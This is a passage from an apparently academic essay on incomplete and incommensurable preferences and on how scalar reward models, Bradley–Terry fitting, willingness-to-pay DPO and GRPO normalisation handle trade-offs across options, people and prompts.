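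The lack of a common unit is a weaker objection to scalar reward than it looks. If someone can rank every lottery over careers, and her preferences meet the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, then they yield a cardinal utility even if "goodness as a career" has no units. Chang would say that this utility misrepresents the value of the careers, but it would still represent the person's preferences correctly, which is all a reward model needs. A critic of scalar reward therefore has to show that people sometimes can't rank their options.

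### The small-improvement argument

The standard example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student of his had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his mother, who had already lost a son to the war. Suppose he knows how much he would contribute to the fight and how miserable his mother would be without him, and still finds neither option better. We might conclude that the two are equally good. The small-improvement argument, which Chang traces to Ronald de Sousa in 1974, is meant to rule that out:

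1. Joining is neither better nor worse than staying.
2. Joining a slightly better-equipped unit ("joining-plus") is better than joining.
3. Joining-plus is not better than staying.
4. If joining and staying were equally good, anything better than joining would also be better than staying. By step 2, joining-plus would then be better than staying, which contradicts step 3. So they are not equally good.
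5. Therefore joining is not better than staying, worse than it, or equally good.

No scalar can reproduce this pattern. If neither joining nor staying gets a higher number, both get the same number, so any number higher than joining's is also higher than staying's.

Chang adds two precautions. The improvement has to bear on what matters in the choice, so adding a dollar to one option proves little if money was never at issue. It also has to be large enough to notice. If the student might have overlooked one extra rifle, we should give the unit ten. A big enough improvement would settle the choice, but the argument only needs some noticeable improvement that leaves it unsettled.

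### What the student's difficulty consists in

Everyone accepts step 2, so a defender of the three familiar relations has to reject step 1 or step 3. Supporters of the epistemic view say that joining is better than staying, worse, or exactly as good, but the student can't tell which. On this view, his judgments in steps 1 and 3 reflect his ignorance. Wang describes this as a minority position.

Chang answers with cases in which the chooser is the authority. Someone tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie, and what matters is which tastes better to her right now. She may find that neither does, and that adding a dollop of cream improves the pie but still doesn't make it taste better than the sorbet. There seems to be no further fact for her to discover. A patient choosing between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches is in the same position when judging which hurts more. For choices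 where nobody has this authority, Chang says that practical certainty is enough. You can be sure enough that you switched off the kitchen lights that you keep walking to work, even if you don't strictly know it. Likewise, the student can be sure enough that neither option is better. An epistemicist could accept Chang's view of the desserts and still doubt her view of the student's choice, which depends on what is right as well as on what he likes.

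Joseph Raz accepts the argument's conclusion that such options are incomparable. Since reasons don't favour either one, he holds that the chooser may go by what he wants. If a pear and a banana are incomparable, wanting the pear makes it rational to choose it, but Raz denies that the want is a reason that could have made the pear better. Chang objects that the want either mattered from the start, in which case Raz counts it twice, or didn't, in which case he has changed the question. She notes that Raz's position makes sense if a rational choice needs only a reason in its favour and no overall reason against it. She rejects that principle, and most of their disagreement depends on it.

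Chang herself thinks the student's options are on a par. She describes the difference in value between two options by its direction and its size. Sorbet tastes better than mud, so the difference between them has both. The difference between a bowl of sorbet and itself has neither. Sorbet and pie are delicious in different ways, so the difference between them has some size, but it favours neither. When options are on a par like this, she thinks, a person can create a reason to choose one by committing herself to it. If the student commits himself to the Free French, he then has a reason to join that he didn't find in the options.

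John Broome thinks it is vague which option is better, just as it can be vague whether a man is bald. The ways to join could range from one in which the student would be useless to one in which he would shorten the war. Staying is better than the first and worse than the last. If some options in the middle were definitely neither better nor worse than staying, that zone would need an upper edge, above which joining is better. It is hard to believe that the edge is sharp, so that one more rifle would make joining better. If the edge were blurred, it would be false there that staying is better, but not quite false that joining is better. Broome thinks this difference is enough to make joining better, so the edge can't be blurred either. He concludes that it is vague throughout the zone which option is better. His critics deny that the difference is enough.

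Chang quickly dismisses vagueness as an explanation. She argues that if it were merely indeterminate what the student should do, he could settle the matter arbitrarily, and the choice wouldn't be hard in the way it plainly is. Broome's supporters can reply that a coin toss seems wrong because so much is at stake, whatever the relation between the options.

Neither parity nor incomparability allows a complete ranking, so the difference between them does not matter to someone building a reward model. The other two readings leave room for a scalar. If the difficulty is ignorance, a correct scalar may exist, and more evidence could help find it. If it is vagueness, there may be many acceptable scalars, one for each way of making "better" precise.

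### Experiments that let people decline to rank

Ordinary choice experiments can't detect incomplete preferences, because they force people to choose. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2015), each participant made 21 choices between two urns of 100 red and black balls and won €15 if a ball of her colour was drawn. The mix in urn A was known and went from all red to all black in steps of five balls. The mix in urn B was unknown and stayed the same. Instead of choosing an urn, participants could pick a middle option, labelled as indifference, which left the choice to a fair random device.

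Someone with complete preferences should be indifferent at one mix at most, because five more balls of her colour make urn A strictly better. About half the participants chose the middle option more than once. When the researchers replaced urn B with a sure payment, hardly anyone did so, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the repeated choices.

But a participant might like the random device because it hedges against an unfavourable mix in urn B. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), reports a further experiment to separate a liking for randomising from incomplete preferences. Among people with the unusual pattern, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete and about a third as if they liked to randomise, while the behaviour of the rest fitted both explanations. So the behaviour of roughly a quarter of all participants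 points to incompleteness alone. Their difficulty concerned the odds in urn B, so it isn't evidence of a conflict between values.

*Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) came closer to testing tastes. More than 1,300 people compared money gambles online, such as one paying $2 if a dictionary's word of the day was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. They could state a preference, say they were indifferent, or say they didn't know. The researchers used each person's answers to estimate their preferences, then paid them based on the choice those estimates predicted for a question they hadn't seen. Answering "I don't know" removed a question from the estimate, so people couldn't use that answer to get a coin toss they might want for its own sake.

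In the main sample, 39 per cent of people said at least once that they couldn't rank two gambles, but this happened in only about 3 per cent of comparisons. Uncertainty about the word of the day explained little of this. Among people who were sure of the odds, 36 per cent still declined to rank at least one pair, compared with 43 per cent of those who weren't sure, and the overall share stayed the same when the researchers announced the odds. It was probably more because people are unsure how much risk they want to take.

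The same people also compared the gambles without the option to decline. Violations of transitivity became far more common, and incompleteness and indifference could account for about a third of them. 95 per cent of people also reversed at least one strict preference they had stated when they could decline. Nielsen and Rigotti read these reversals as hidden incompleteness, partly because they cluster on the questions that other people declined to answer. Ordinary error would also cluster on difficult questions, so the 39 per cent is better evidence than the 95 per cent. The reversals also give the epistemic view some support, since they suggest that we have less authority over our own tastes than the dessert example assumes.

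The figure of 3 per cent should give a developer only limited comfort, because two sums of money are about the easiest things to compare. Nielsen and Rigotti themselves say that forced choices probably approximate people's tastes fairly well in simple experiments, but when they made the gambles more complex and ambiguous, the share of people who declined at least once rose to 76 per cent. Neither team asked about anything like the student's choice. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) devised a test that rewards honest answers. With it, they too found choices that broad classes of complete preferences can't explain, along with randomising that comes from indifference or hedging.

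### A set of utility functions

Dropping completeness doesn't mean giving up on mathematics. Robert Aumann began to work out utility theory without it in 1962, and later authors showed that if a person's preferences satisfy the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, with continuity slightly strengthened, a set U of utility functions can represent them:

x is at least as good as y if and only if E[u(x)] ≥ E[u(y)] for every u in U,

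where E[u(x)] is the expected utility of lottery x. If the functions disagree about two options, the person leaves them unranked. If U contains only one function, we are back with ordinary expected utility.

Suppose we score the student's options by how much they help the war effort and how much they help his mother. He isn't sure how to weigh the two, but he thinks the war effort should get between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight. We can add the option of joining a resistance cell near home, which would do a little for both.

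| Option | Help to the war | Help to his mother | Utility with 60% on the war | Utility with 40% on the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join | 10 | 2 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Join-plus | 11 | 2 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| Stay | 2 | 10 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Local cell | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Join-plus is better than joining under both weightings, and so under every weighting in between. Staying is unranked against either of them, as the small-improvement argument requires. Joining is better than staying only when its help to the war exceeds 14, and worse only when that help is below about 7.3.

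The local cell is not worse than joining or staying, because each of them scores lower than 5.5 under one of the weightings. Yet no permitted weighting puts the cell first. With equal weights, joining and staying both score 6. A coin toss between joining and staying has an expected utility of 6 under every weighting, so it is definitely better than the cell. If the student may choose anything that no other option beats, he may choose the cell. A more careful rule would allow only options that are best under at least one of his utility functions.

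This use of a range resembles Sen's partial comparability, but here the range describes one person's trade-offs. Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, whom Wang follows, interpret the functions as different rankings that the student could permissibly have. On Broome's view they could be ways of making "better" precise, and on the epistemic view they are candidates for the true ranking. The mathematics is the same on all three readings, so we can't use it to decide which is right. It also produces the sharp boundaries that Broome finds incredible, since the choice is open at a score of 13.9 but settled at 14.1.

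### Harsanyi's theorem without completeness

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem assumed that everyone, including society, can rank every pair of lotteries. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, give each person a set of utility functions instead, and society a set of its own. They assume that if everyone finds p at least as good as q, so does society. Under a technical condition, this holds exactly when every function in society's set has the form

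u₀ = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ + γ,

where each uᵢ comes from person i's set, no weight θᵢ is negative, and γ is a constant. So weighted sums survive, but there may be many of them, and each may use different weights and different functions.

Harsanyi's original premise covers only cases where everyone is indifferent, so it constrains society's preferences much less here, because people with incomplete preferences are seldom indifferent. Danan and colleagues give an example with four outcomes. One person has a single utility function, (1, 1, 0, 0). The other has a set built from two functions, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1, 0). Only identical lotteries leave both people indifferent, so the premise rules out no social preference. Society could then have the utilities (4, 1, 1, 0), which equal the first person's function plus twice the second person's first function minus the second person's other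 function, so the second person counts positively in one respect and negatively in another.

The stronger premise prevents this, but it still allows society to rank options that its members leave unranked. Suppose Ana and Ben are advising the student, and each accepts exactly the range of weightings in his table. A planner could adopt only the weighting with 60 per cent on the war. She would then rank joining above staying, although neither Ana nor Ben does, and would still satisfy the Pareto principle because she overrode no ranking they shared.

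Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, object that Ana and Ben do agree that joining is not at least as good as staying. They add a second principle, that if nobody finds p at least as good as q, society must not either. If there is some pair of outcomes that everyone ranks the same way under all their functions, this principle implies that for any choice of one function from each person, society's set must contain a weighted sum of those functions. The planner can therefore no longer discard a weighting that everybody accepts. With both principles in force, if everyone has the same set of functions, society must have that set too.

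The principle counts against fitting one scalar reward to a group. If everyone leaves joining and staying unranked, applying the principle in each direction means society must leave them unranked too, which a scalar can't do. Whether we should accept the principle depends on what people mean when they decline to rank. If Ana has thought about it and judged that neither option is at least as good as the other, a planner who ranks them contradicts her. If she has only reserved judgment, as Kurata and Nakamura often put it, she has no view for the planner to contradict and might welcome a decision.

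Allowing incomplete preferences does not make it easier to compare utility between people. Danan and colleagues note that the weights are even less unique than in Harsanyi's version, because society also has to select utility functions from each person's set.

According to *Graph Aggregation* (2016), Arrow's theorem doesn't apply when rankings may be incomplete. A group could rank one answer above another only when all its members do. In the three-person cycle of brief, thorough and cautious answers, this rule leaves all three unranked, which avoids both a cycle and a dictator. But Maria Silvia Pini and others proved in 2009 that a dictator is again unavoidable if every ranking must have a top option or a bottom one. An assistant that must give a single best answer needs a top option, so it can't rely on incomplete rankings to avoid Arrow's result.

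### Objections to scalar objectives in AI

In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Bryce Goodman (2021) uses parity to argue that AI can't and shouldn't resolve some choices. Machine learning always needs an objective function, which reduces a complex problem to one number. Researchers such as Stuart Russell hope to align AI by learning a person's reward function from her behaviour. Suppose Alice picks apple pie over lemon sorbet. A system that assumes completeness infers that she finds the pie at least as good as the sorbet, and predicts that she will prefer pie with cream to sorbet. If pie and sorbet are on a par for her, the inference is false and the prediction is unsupported.

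That objection to the inference is sound, but Goodman's conclusion about AI in general doesn't follow from it. An objective function scores how well a system performs, which need not involve scoring desserts. Developers could train a system to predict whether Alice will call one dessert better than another, worse, equal or impossible to rank. Its error rate would be a single number even though its answers fall into four categories. The limit applies only to systems whose objective is meant to be Alice's utility.

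In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that machines should recognise hard choices and bring in a person. She holds that a machine facing uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness may in principle toss a coin, because the relation between the options doesn't forbid it, but that it may not do so when the options are on a par. So on her account a designer would have to know which reading of the student's difficulty is right before deciding whether the machine should ask him.

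Wang shares Chang's and Goodman's concern but thinks they argue for it badly. In Wang's view, they don't say which kind of AI they mean or explain why machines must recognise hard choices when nobody has required this of ordinary software. Wang also objects that they define hard choices by how reasons relate, although no current AI system responds to reasons. Wang's complaint that they offer no constructive proposal seems harsh on Chang, who does offer one. Her proposal has limits, though, because a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would defeat its purpose and might cause a crash.

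Wang looks at how systems handle several objectives, rather than at reasons. One common method is a weighted sum. The planning software in a self-driving car typically combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use into one score, with weights that engineers tune in test scenarios, and picks the path with the best score. Like any scalar, that score can't represent two paths as incommensurable.

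The main alternative is to compute a Pareto front, the set of options that can't be improved on one objective without a loss on another. Researchers simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donor livers in the United States, recorded deaths, regional inequality and transport distance under each, and left policymakers to choose from the front. This avoids fixing the weights, but two options on the front aren't necessarily incommensurable. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake can both be on a front if one objective is pleasure, even though the choice between them is easy. A front also can't distinguish incommensurability from indifference. Three apples and four oranges are on the same front as one apple and seven oranges, whether a shopper finds the two bundles equally good or can't rank them.

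Wang's point also limits what we can conclude from an earlier argument against scalar reward. In *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022), Peter Vamplew and colleagues answered Silver's "reward-is-enough" hypothesis by arguing that agents should learn from several separate rewards, partly because a single number makes unsafe behaviour more likely. Separate rewards preserve information about each objective, but a system also needs to know which trade-offs a person accepts to distinguish hard choices from easy ones.

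As a remedy, Wang suggests giving a system several reward models with slightly different weights and having it prefer an option only if every model scores that option higher. When the models disagree, the system treats the choice as hard, even if one option is slightly improved. This design applies the student's set of utility functions, and Wang presents it as a concept, not a tested method. Someone would still have to decide which weights are permissible. Reward models can also disagree because they were trained on too little data, and the disagreement would look the same from outside. To interpret disagreement as incommensurability, the designer would have to know that the models differ only in their permissible weights.

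A language model can already produce text that calls a choice hard and explains why. Wang doesn't count this as identifying a hard choice, because the model is predicting text and has no stake in the options. But a model that reliably predicts which choices are hard would be enough for a developer who only wants to know when to consult the user. Wang doubts that people could supply the labels to train such a model, since few can tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. However, Nielsen and Rigotti's participants, who had no training in philosophy, used "indifferent" and "I don't know" as distinct answers, so the problem may be less severe than Wang fears, at least for simple options.

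Wang argues that even a system that recognised hard choices couldn't resolve them as people do. The student can deliberate until he cares more about one side, which changes his preferences, but current systems can only pick an option. Wang is unsure whether we should want machines to do more, because one that could revise its own objectives might do so in ways that harm us.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning a system with standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than with anyone's preferences. Wang replies that the standards for a role can conflict too. An assistant that should be both honest and kind will sometimes have to choose between answers that its role's standards don't rank.

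### Whether some scalar describes the choices anyway

A defender of scalar reward can grant that people's values are incomplete but argue that an AI system still has to act, and that some scalar describes whatever it chooses. This is trivially true for a single choice. If the student joins, we assign 1 to joining and 0 to everything else. We could have described staying the same way, so we learn nothing from the description about what he values.

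The claim can be false when it covers several choices. Suppose the student settles hard choices arbitrarily, and picks staying over joining-plus but plain joining over staying. He would also pick joining-plus over joining. No scalar can describe these choices, because it would have to put staying above joining-plus, joining-plus above joining, and joining above staying. He may also regret the result, because if he gives up joining-plus to stay, and then gives up staying to join, he ends with something definitely worse than he started with. He could avoid this by remembering what he turned down, but then his choice between staying and joining would depend on his history, and no scalar over the options alone could describe it.

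Reward models avoid contradiction by treating inconsistent choices as noise. Suppose the student chooses staying over either way of joining half the time, and picks joining-plus over joining 95 per cent of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives joining a reward of 0, staying about 0.66 and joining-plus about 1.33. It predicts that he will choose staying over joining, and joining-plus over staying, 66 per cent of the time, but the true figure for both is 50 per cent. A system that maximised this reward would always choose joining-plus over staying, though he has no such preference.

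The defender's best case is a system that adopts one function from the student's set and sticks to it. Its choices are consistent and can't be made to cycle, and it never picks an option that is worse under every weighting the student accepts. It also avoids the local cell, which a system that only looked for unbeaten options might choose. A scalar describes everything this system does, so incompleteness in a person's values doesn't show that a machine acting for him needs more than a scalar to act coherently.

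But the student's preferences didn't determine that scalar. A system that put 60 per cent of the weight on the war would send him to fight, and one that put 40 per cent on it would keep him at home, yet both would be consistent with every preference he has. A system could use the range of weights he accepts to recognise that it should consult him, but fitting a single function to his choices discards that range.

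## What one person's reward model must compare

An assistant that serves only Ana never has to weigh her gains against Ben's, so its developer can set aside some of the disagreement among the four positions, which is mostly about how to combine people. Serving one person still requires comparisons, however. Training that improves the assistant's medical answers may make its letters a little clumsier, and someone has to decide whether the trade is worthwhile. Ana's judgments also come from different occasions, when she is more or less attentive, and reflect several objectives, such as accuracy and tone. A scalar reward puts all of this on one scale.

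Ana can tell us which trade-offs within her own life she would accept, unless the options are incommensurable for her, but no choice that she or Ben makes reveals how her utility compares with his. With one principal, a developer could usually collect the information needed to set a common unit, but the standard training data leave it out.

### What Bradley–Terry data fix

Let r(x, y) be the reward for giving answer y to prompt x, a prompt being whatever the user types. People compare two answers to the same prompt. If they choose y over y′ with probability p, the Bradley–Terry formula implies

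r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = log(p / (1 − p)).

If Ana picks y 90 per cent of the time, the reward gap is about 2.2, and at 99 per cent it is about 4.6. Enough repeated choices would determine the gap between any two answers to the same prompt.

They don't determine how the level of reward differs from one prompt to the next. We can add 50 to the reward for every answer to a medical question, and nothing to the rewards for letters, without changing any predicted choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility. This does no harm in training, because the assistant chooses its answers but not Ana's questions, so every version of the assistant gets the same extra 50.

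The unit is a bigger problem. Suppose Ana's utility is u, and she chooses y over y′ with probability σ(β(u(x, y) − u(x, y′))), where σ is the logistic function and β measures how reliably her choices follow her utility. The fitted reward is then β times u, plus a constant for each prompt. If β is constant, it scales all utility differences equally and doesn't affect trade-offs between prompts. According to *MixDPO* (2026), existing methods typically assume one β for every prompt, annotator and context.

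Suppose Ana judges letters in the morning and medical answers in the evening, when she is tired. When an improvement to a letter and an improvement to a medical answer matter equally to her, she picks the better letter 90 per cent of the time and the better medical answer 70 per cent of the time. The fitted reward gaps are 2.2 and 0.85, so the medical improvement gets less than 40 per cent of the weight of the letter improvement.

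The problem can arise even when people aren't tired. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two improvements that people would choose almost every time. One removes an obvious spelling mistake, and the other replaces dangerously wrong health advice with accurate information. If people choose each improvement 99 per cent of the time, both have a reward gap of 4.6. How often people choose an answer depends on both how much better it is and how easily they can see that it is better.

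*ResponseRank* (2025) takes a more favourable view of standard reward models. On this view, people choose more consistently when the difference in utility is larger, so the fitted differences do represent strength of preference. This is plausible when the comparisons are similar, such as two pairs of letters that differ only in tone. It is less plausible when one pair has an obvious but trivial difference and the other has a serious one.

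Even if we knew the level of noise, Ana's choices would fit more than one scale of utility. As Lambert explains, the Bradley–Terry formula can also give each option a positive strength s, so that people choose it over another with probability s/(s + s′). Setting s = eʳ produces the version above. Ana's choices reveal differences in utility if her utility is r, but only ratios if it is s, because utilities of 3 and 1 produce the same 75 per cent preference as 300 and 100. In the second case, the utilities for each prompt have their own unknown multiplier.

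### Prompts in the place of people

Whitfill and Slocum work out what a developer would need to know to find the model that a person likes best. They treat a language model as a rule that gives each prompt a lottery over answers, and assume that the person's preferences over models satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. There is then a reward r such that she ranks models by their expected reward, added up over prompts. Two rewards r₁ and r₂ produce the same ranking exactly when

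r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x)

for some positive number a and some constant b(x) for each prompt. A sum over people permits the same changes, a common multiplier and a separate constant for each person, so Ana's prompts now stand where Ana and Ben stood. (The common multiplier does matter once developers subtract a penalty for straying from the original model, because doubling every reward then has the same effect as halving the penalty.)

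Their impossibility theorem has a short proof, which uses two models that are each better on one of two prompts. Two possible principals agree about which answer to each prompt is better but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they prefer different models. Both would give identical comparisons. An algorithm that uses only those comparisons, however many it gets, must therefore pick the same model for both principals, and that model is wrong for one of them. In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, one model fixes a medical error, which is worth 100, and the other makes two minor improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, although the first is far better overall.

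The theorem applies to data that record only which answer is better. It doesn't rule out learning from noise, since repeated choices would reveal the right exchanges if β were the same everywhere and utility were r. Whitfill and Slocum reply that real datasets usually contain one comparison for each pair of answers, so nobody observes how often people would choose each one. A reward model can partly make up for this by pooling similar pairs. But Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, point out that these assumptions about noise are mostly impossible to verify.

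None of this would matter if one model could give the best answer to every prompt, because that model would have the highest total under any positive weights. Training involves trade-offs between prompts because models have limited capacity and are kept close to the original model. Whitfill and Slocum looked for these trade-offs during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They tracked 100 validation examples. The average loss fell, but 27 per cent of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Mislabelled comparisons could account for some of these increases, so we can't assume that each was caused by an improvement elsewhere.

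Zhao and colleagues show that the loss can be large even when all judges agree. They treat prompts as voters and the strategies a model has learned as candidates. A model that can't tell easy questions from hard ones has to use the same strategy on both. Suppose it can either answer directly or check its work. On each of two easy questions, a direct answer is worth 1 and a checked one 0.9, because it is longer. On a hard question, the direct answer is wrong and worth 0, and the checked one is worth 1. Checking has the higher total, 2.8 to 2, but loses two of the three comparisons.

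In the worst case, any training method achieves only a fraction of the possible utility, even with unlimited, noiseless comparisons. Zhao and colleagues prove that the ratio of the best achievable utility to the utility actually achieved can grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies, even if the strategies' utilities sum to 1 on every prompt (the unit-sum rule applied to prompts). Without that restriction, the ratio can grow in proportion to the number of strategies, even if choices have Bradley–Terry noise of the kind that reveals only ratios.

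Reasoning models may be a practical example. Zhao and colleagues took 50 questions, generated two correct answers to each, one direct and one that went back over its own steps, and used Gemini 2.0 Pro in place of a human judge. It preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. Human judges might behave differently, but the result fits the concern that people who compare finished answers will penalise checking that turns out to have been unnecessary.

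A lottery question would show how much more Ana values one correction than another, which the comparisons do not. Suppose she is indifferent between having the spelling mistake corrected for certain and having a 1-in-500 chance that the medical advice is corrected. The medical correction is then worth 500 times as much to her. Zhao and colleagues cite a theorem that a small number of such cardinal judgments is enough to keep the worst-case ratio below a constant. Under the theorem, the number needed grows only with the squared logarithm of the number of strategies.

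### Asking people what they would pay

Whitfill and Slocum instead hired five labelers to state the most they would pay to replace the worse of two answers with the better one. The dataset contains over 25,000 of these judgments, and the labelers reported that each took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than an ordinary comparison. Training then fits the reward gap between the two answers to the stated amount by minimising the squared error. If an extra dollar is always worth the same to the principal, and the data cover all prompts and pairs of answers, this method finds the model she likes best.

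A version of DPO trained on willingness-to-pay amounts predicted held-out amounts with 55.92 per cent lower squared error than ordinary DPO. Whitfill and Slocum infer that the amounts contain information, since they would expect the two errors to be similar if the amounts were noise. But a model trained to predict noise by squared error learns to predict the average, so its error is the variance of the amounts. Predictions with the same average and variance as the amounts, but unrelated to them, have twice that error. The error could therefore fall by about half even if the amounts contained no information about strength of preference.

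They also hold that Bradley–Terry implies a logistic distribution of amounts, and observe that the real distribution is more peaked. This argument is also weak, because the formula restricts the noise in choices between two given answers but leaves open how the size of the gap varies from one pair to another.

Their tests of trained models are more informative. In the most direct test, labelers compared two models that differed on only three prompts, so they could say which model they preferred overall. The method using amounts favoured the preferred model in 90 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83 per cent for ordinary DPO. In a second test, which used simulated preferences with exact reward differences as labels, the method achieved 50 per cent higher average reward. This result shows what the method could do with perfect amounts, since the test measured the same reward that had produced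 the labels.

A third test trained a language model, Mistral-7B, on the labelers' actual answers:

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | DPO with amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Gives the preferred answer, differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
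| Gives the preferred answer, differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The new method gets about as many prompts right as the old one. As the theory predicts, it gets more of the important ones right but does worse on style. The size of the advantage is uncertain because it depends heavily on the penalty for straying from the original model. With a much weaker penalty, the advantage in the second row grows from about 4 points to 28. The two methods perform about equally on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

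Whitfill and Slocum say they do not face a problem of social choice because they are trying to satisfy one preference, the developer's. Yet they divide each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation. They justify this with their result that multiplying the reward by a constant changes nothing, but that result requires the same constant for all prompts, and here each of the five labelers has their own. Each training example came from a single labeler, so the division multiplies the rewards for different prompts by different numbers, which can change the ranking of models.

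Suppose Ben's amounts vary twice as much as Ana's. He may name larger hypothetical amounts for the same strength of preference, in which case dividing each person's amounts by their spread corrects two badly calibrated measurements of what the developer wants. Or he may care more about the quality of answers, and then the division is variance normalisation between people, a convention for giving them equal influence. We can't tell from the amounts alone which explanation is right.

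Stated willingness to pay has other limits. Nobody paid anything, although Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence that hypothetical and real payments are often not very different. The labelers priced answers to other people's questions, and could price a danger only if they noticed it. On a small set of shared examples, they agreed about 67 per cent of the time. Some labelers gave values relative to a reference improvement instead of dollar amounts, so the dataset mixes two kinds of question.

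Some developers collect graded judgments, such as "slightly better" and "much better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) learns thresholds that divide reward gaps into these grades, and reports predictions within one grade of the true label about 85 per cent of the time. If the thresholds are the same for every prompt, "much better" has to mean the same size of improvement in a letter as in medical advice. Meta used grades to set a minimum reward gap when training Llama 2. According to Lambert, it dropped this for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk as training scaled up.

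### Dividing by a prompt's standard deviation

Even if Ana priced every improvement correctly, and the reward model reproduced her prices, a later step in training might discard them. DeepSeek introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is now popular for training models to reason. The language model writes several answers to a prompt, and each gets a reward. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

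A = (reward − group's mean reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The table follows two prompts with two answers each.

| Prompt | Rewards | After subtracting the mean | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 0 and 10 | −5 and +5 | −1 and +1 |
| Spelling | 0 and 0.1 | −0.05 and +0.05 | −1 and +1 |

GRPO can give two pairs of answers the same advantages even when the reward gap in one pair is a hundred times as large as in the other. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two answers, only the sign of the difference in reward remains. With larger groups, the advantages preserve the relative sizes of the gaps within a prompt, but not how large those gaps are compared with gaps on other prompts. This is variance normalisation applied to prompts instead of people, and it happens whether or not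 anyone meant to treat the prompts as equally important.

In 2025, Liu and colleagues objected that the division biases training by difficulty and proposed leaving it out, a variant called Dr. GRPO. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate the effect when an automatic checker gives each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If k of G answers are right, the standard deviation is

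σ = √(k(G − k)) / G.

The size of a prompt's update is proportional to σ in GRPO and to σ² in Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by σ. With eight answers, σ is 0.5 for an even split and about 0.33 if only one is right, so a prompt with one right answer counts 66 per cent as much as an evenly split one in GRPO and 44 per cent as much in Dr. GRPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes GRPO as emphasising almost-decided prompts over contested ones. That is true of the advantage given to the one unusual answer, but not of the prompt's total update.

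With large groups, GRPO in effect maximises the sum over prompts of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the chance of a right answer, whereas Dr. GRPO maximises the sum of p. These objectives can favour different models. Raising p from 5 to 10 per cent on a hard prompt adds 0.19 to GRPO's sum, and raising it from 50 to 58 per cent on another adds 0.16. GRPO therefore favours the first change, while Dr. GRPO favours the second because it raises p by more. Bay and Yearick estimate that on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards raises the share of the training signal from very easy and very hard prompts from 13.9 to 24.7 per cent.

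Whether that is a fault depends on the goal of training. Lambert points out that without the division, problems where only a few attempts succeed count for less, and these may be the ones a model can learn most from. In a small controlled run by Bay and Yearick, GRPO made progress on the hardest prompts where Dr. GRPO stalled. However, *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that the division only rescales a separate bias, which arises when training uses only groups that contain both right and wrong answers. In one test in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, on a dataset of public opinion, dividing had no clear effect with two answers per prompt and made results slightly worse with four.

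This dispute is mainly about how well models learn, and weights that speed up learning may not match what Ana cares about. Leaving out the division doesn't supply the right weights either. A checker that gives 1 for any right answer scores a trivial puzzle and a drug dose calculation on the same 0-to-1 scale, so it has already normalised the prompts before GRPO begins.

### Whether training still ends in one number

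Developers now use checkers and written criteria alongside reward models fitted to comparisons. In the methods Lambert describes in his book (latest version September 2026), the reinforcement learning update still takes the direction that makes an output more likely and multiplies it by a single number measuring how good the output was. When a model works through a task with many tool calls, that number typically comes from one reward at the end. Some methods score intermediate steps, but GRPO then gives each step a single number by adding up the normalised scores of the steps that follow.

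Rubrics come closest to keeping objectives separate. A rubric is a list of criteria for answers to a particular prompt. A language model usually writes the list, and another model can check an answer against each criterion. In one set of instructions that Lambert reproduces, good features get weights from 1 to 5, common mistakes get −1 or −2, and a criterion is "essential" if omitting it makes the answer invalid. But if the developer simply adds the weights, an answer that omits an essential drug warning worth 5 but meets three optional criteria worth 2 each scores 6, while an answer that contains only the warning scores 5.

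The weights also have to be comparable across prompts. A language model that writes one rubric at a time may give a weight of 5 to both the key fact in a physics exercise and the drug warning without comparing them. If a developer tries to correct this by multiplying all the weights for the medical prompt by 20, GRPO's division cancels the change.

Some rubrics mark certain criteria as hard rules, and a developer could reject any answer that breaks one before adding up the scores for the rest. An answer that lacked a required warning then couldn't make up for it with points from optional criteria. According to Lambert, much of the leading research is hidden inside large technology companies, so we can't tell from public accounts how widely developers do this.

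## What pooled comparisons reveal about average welfare

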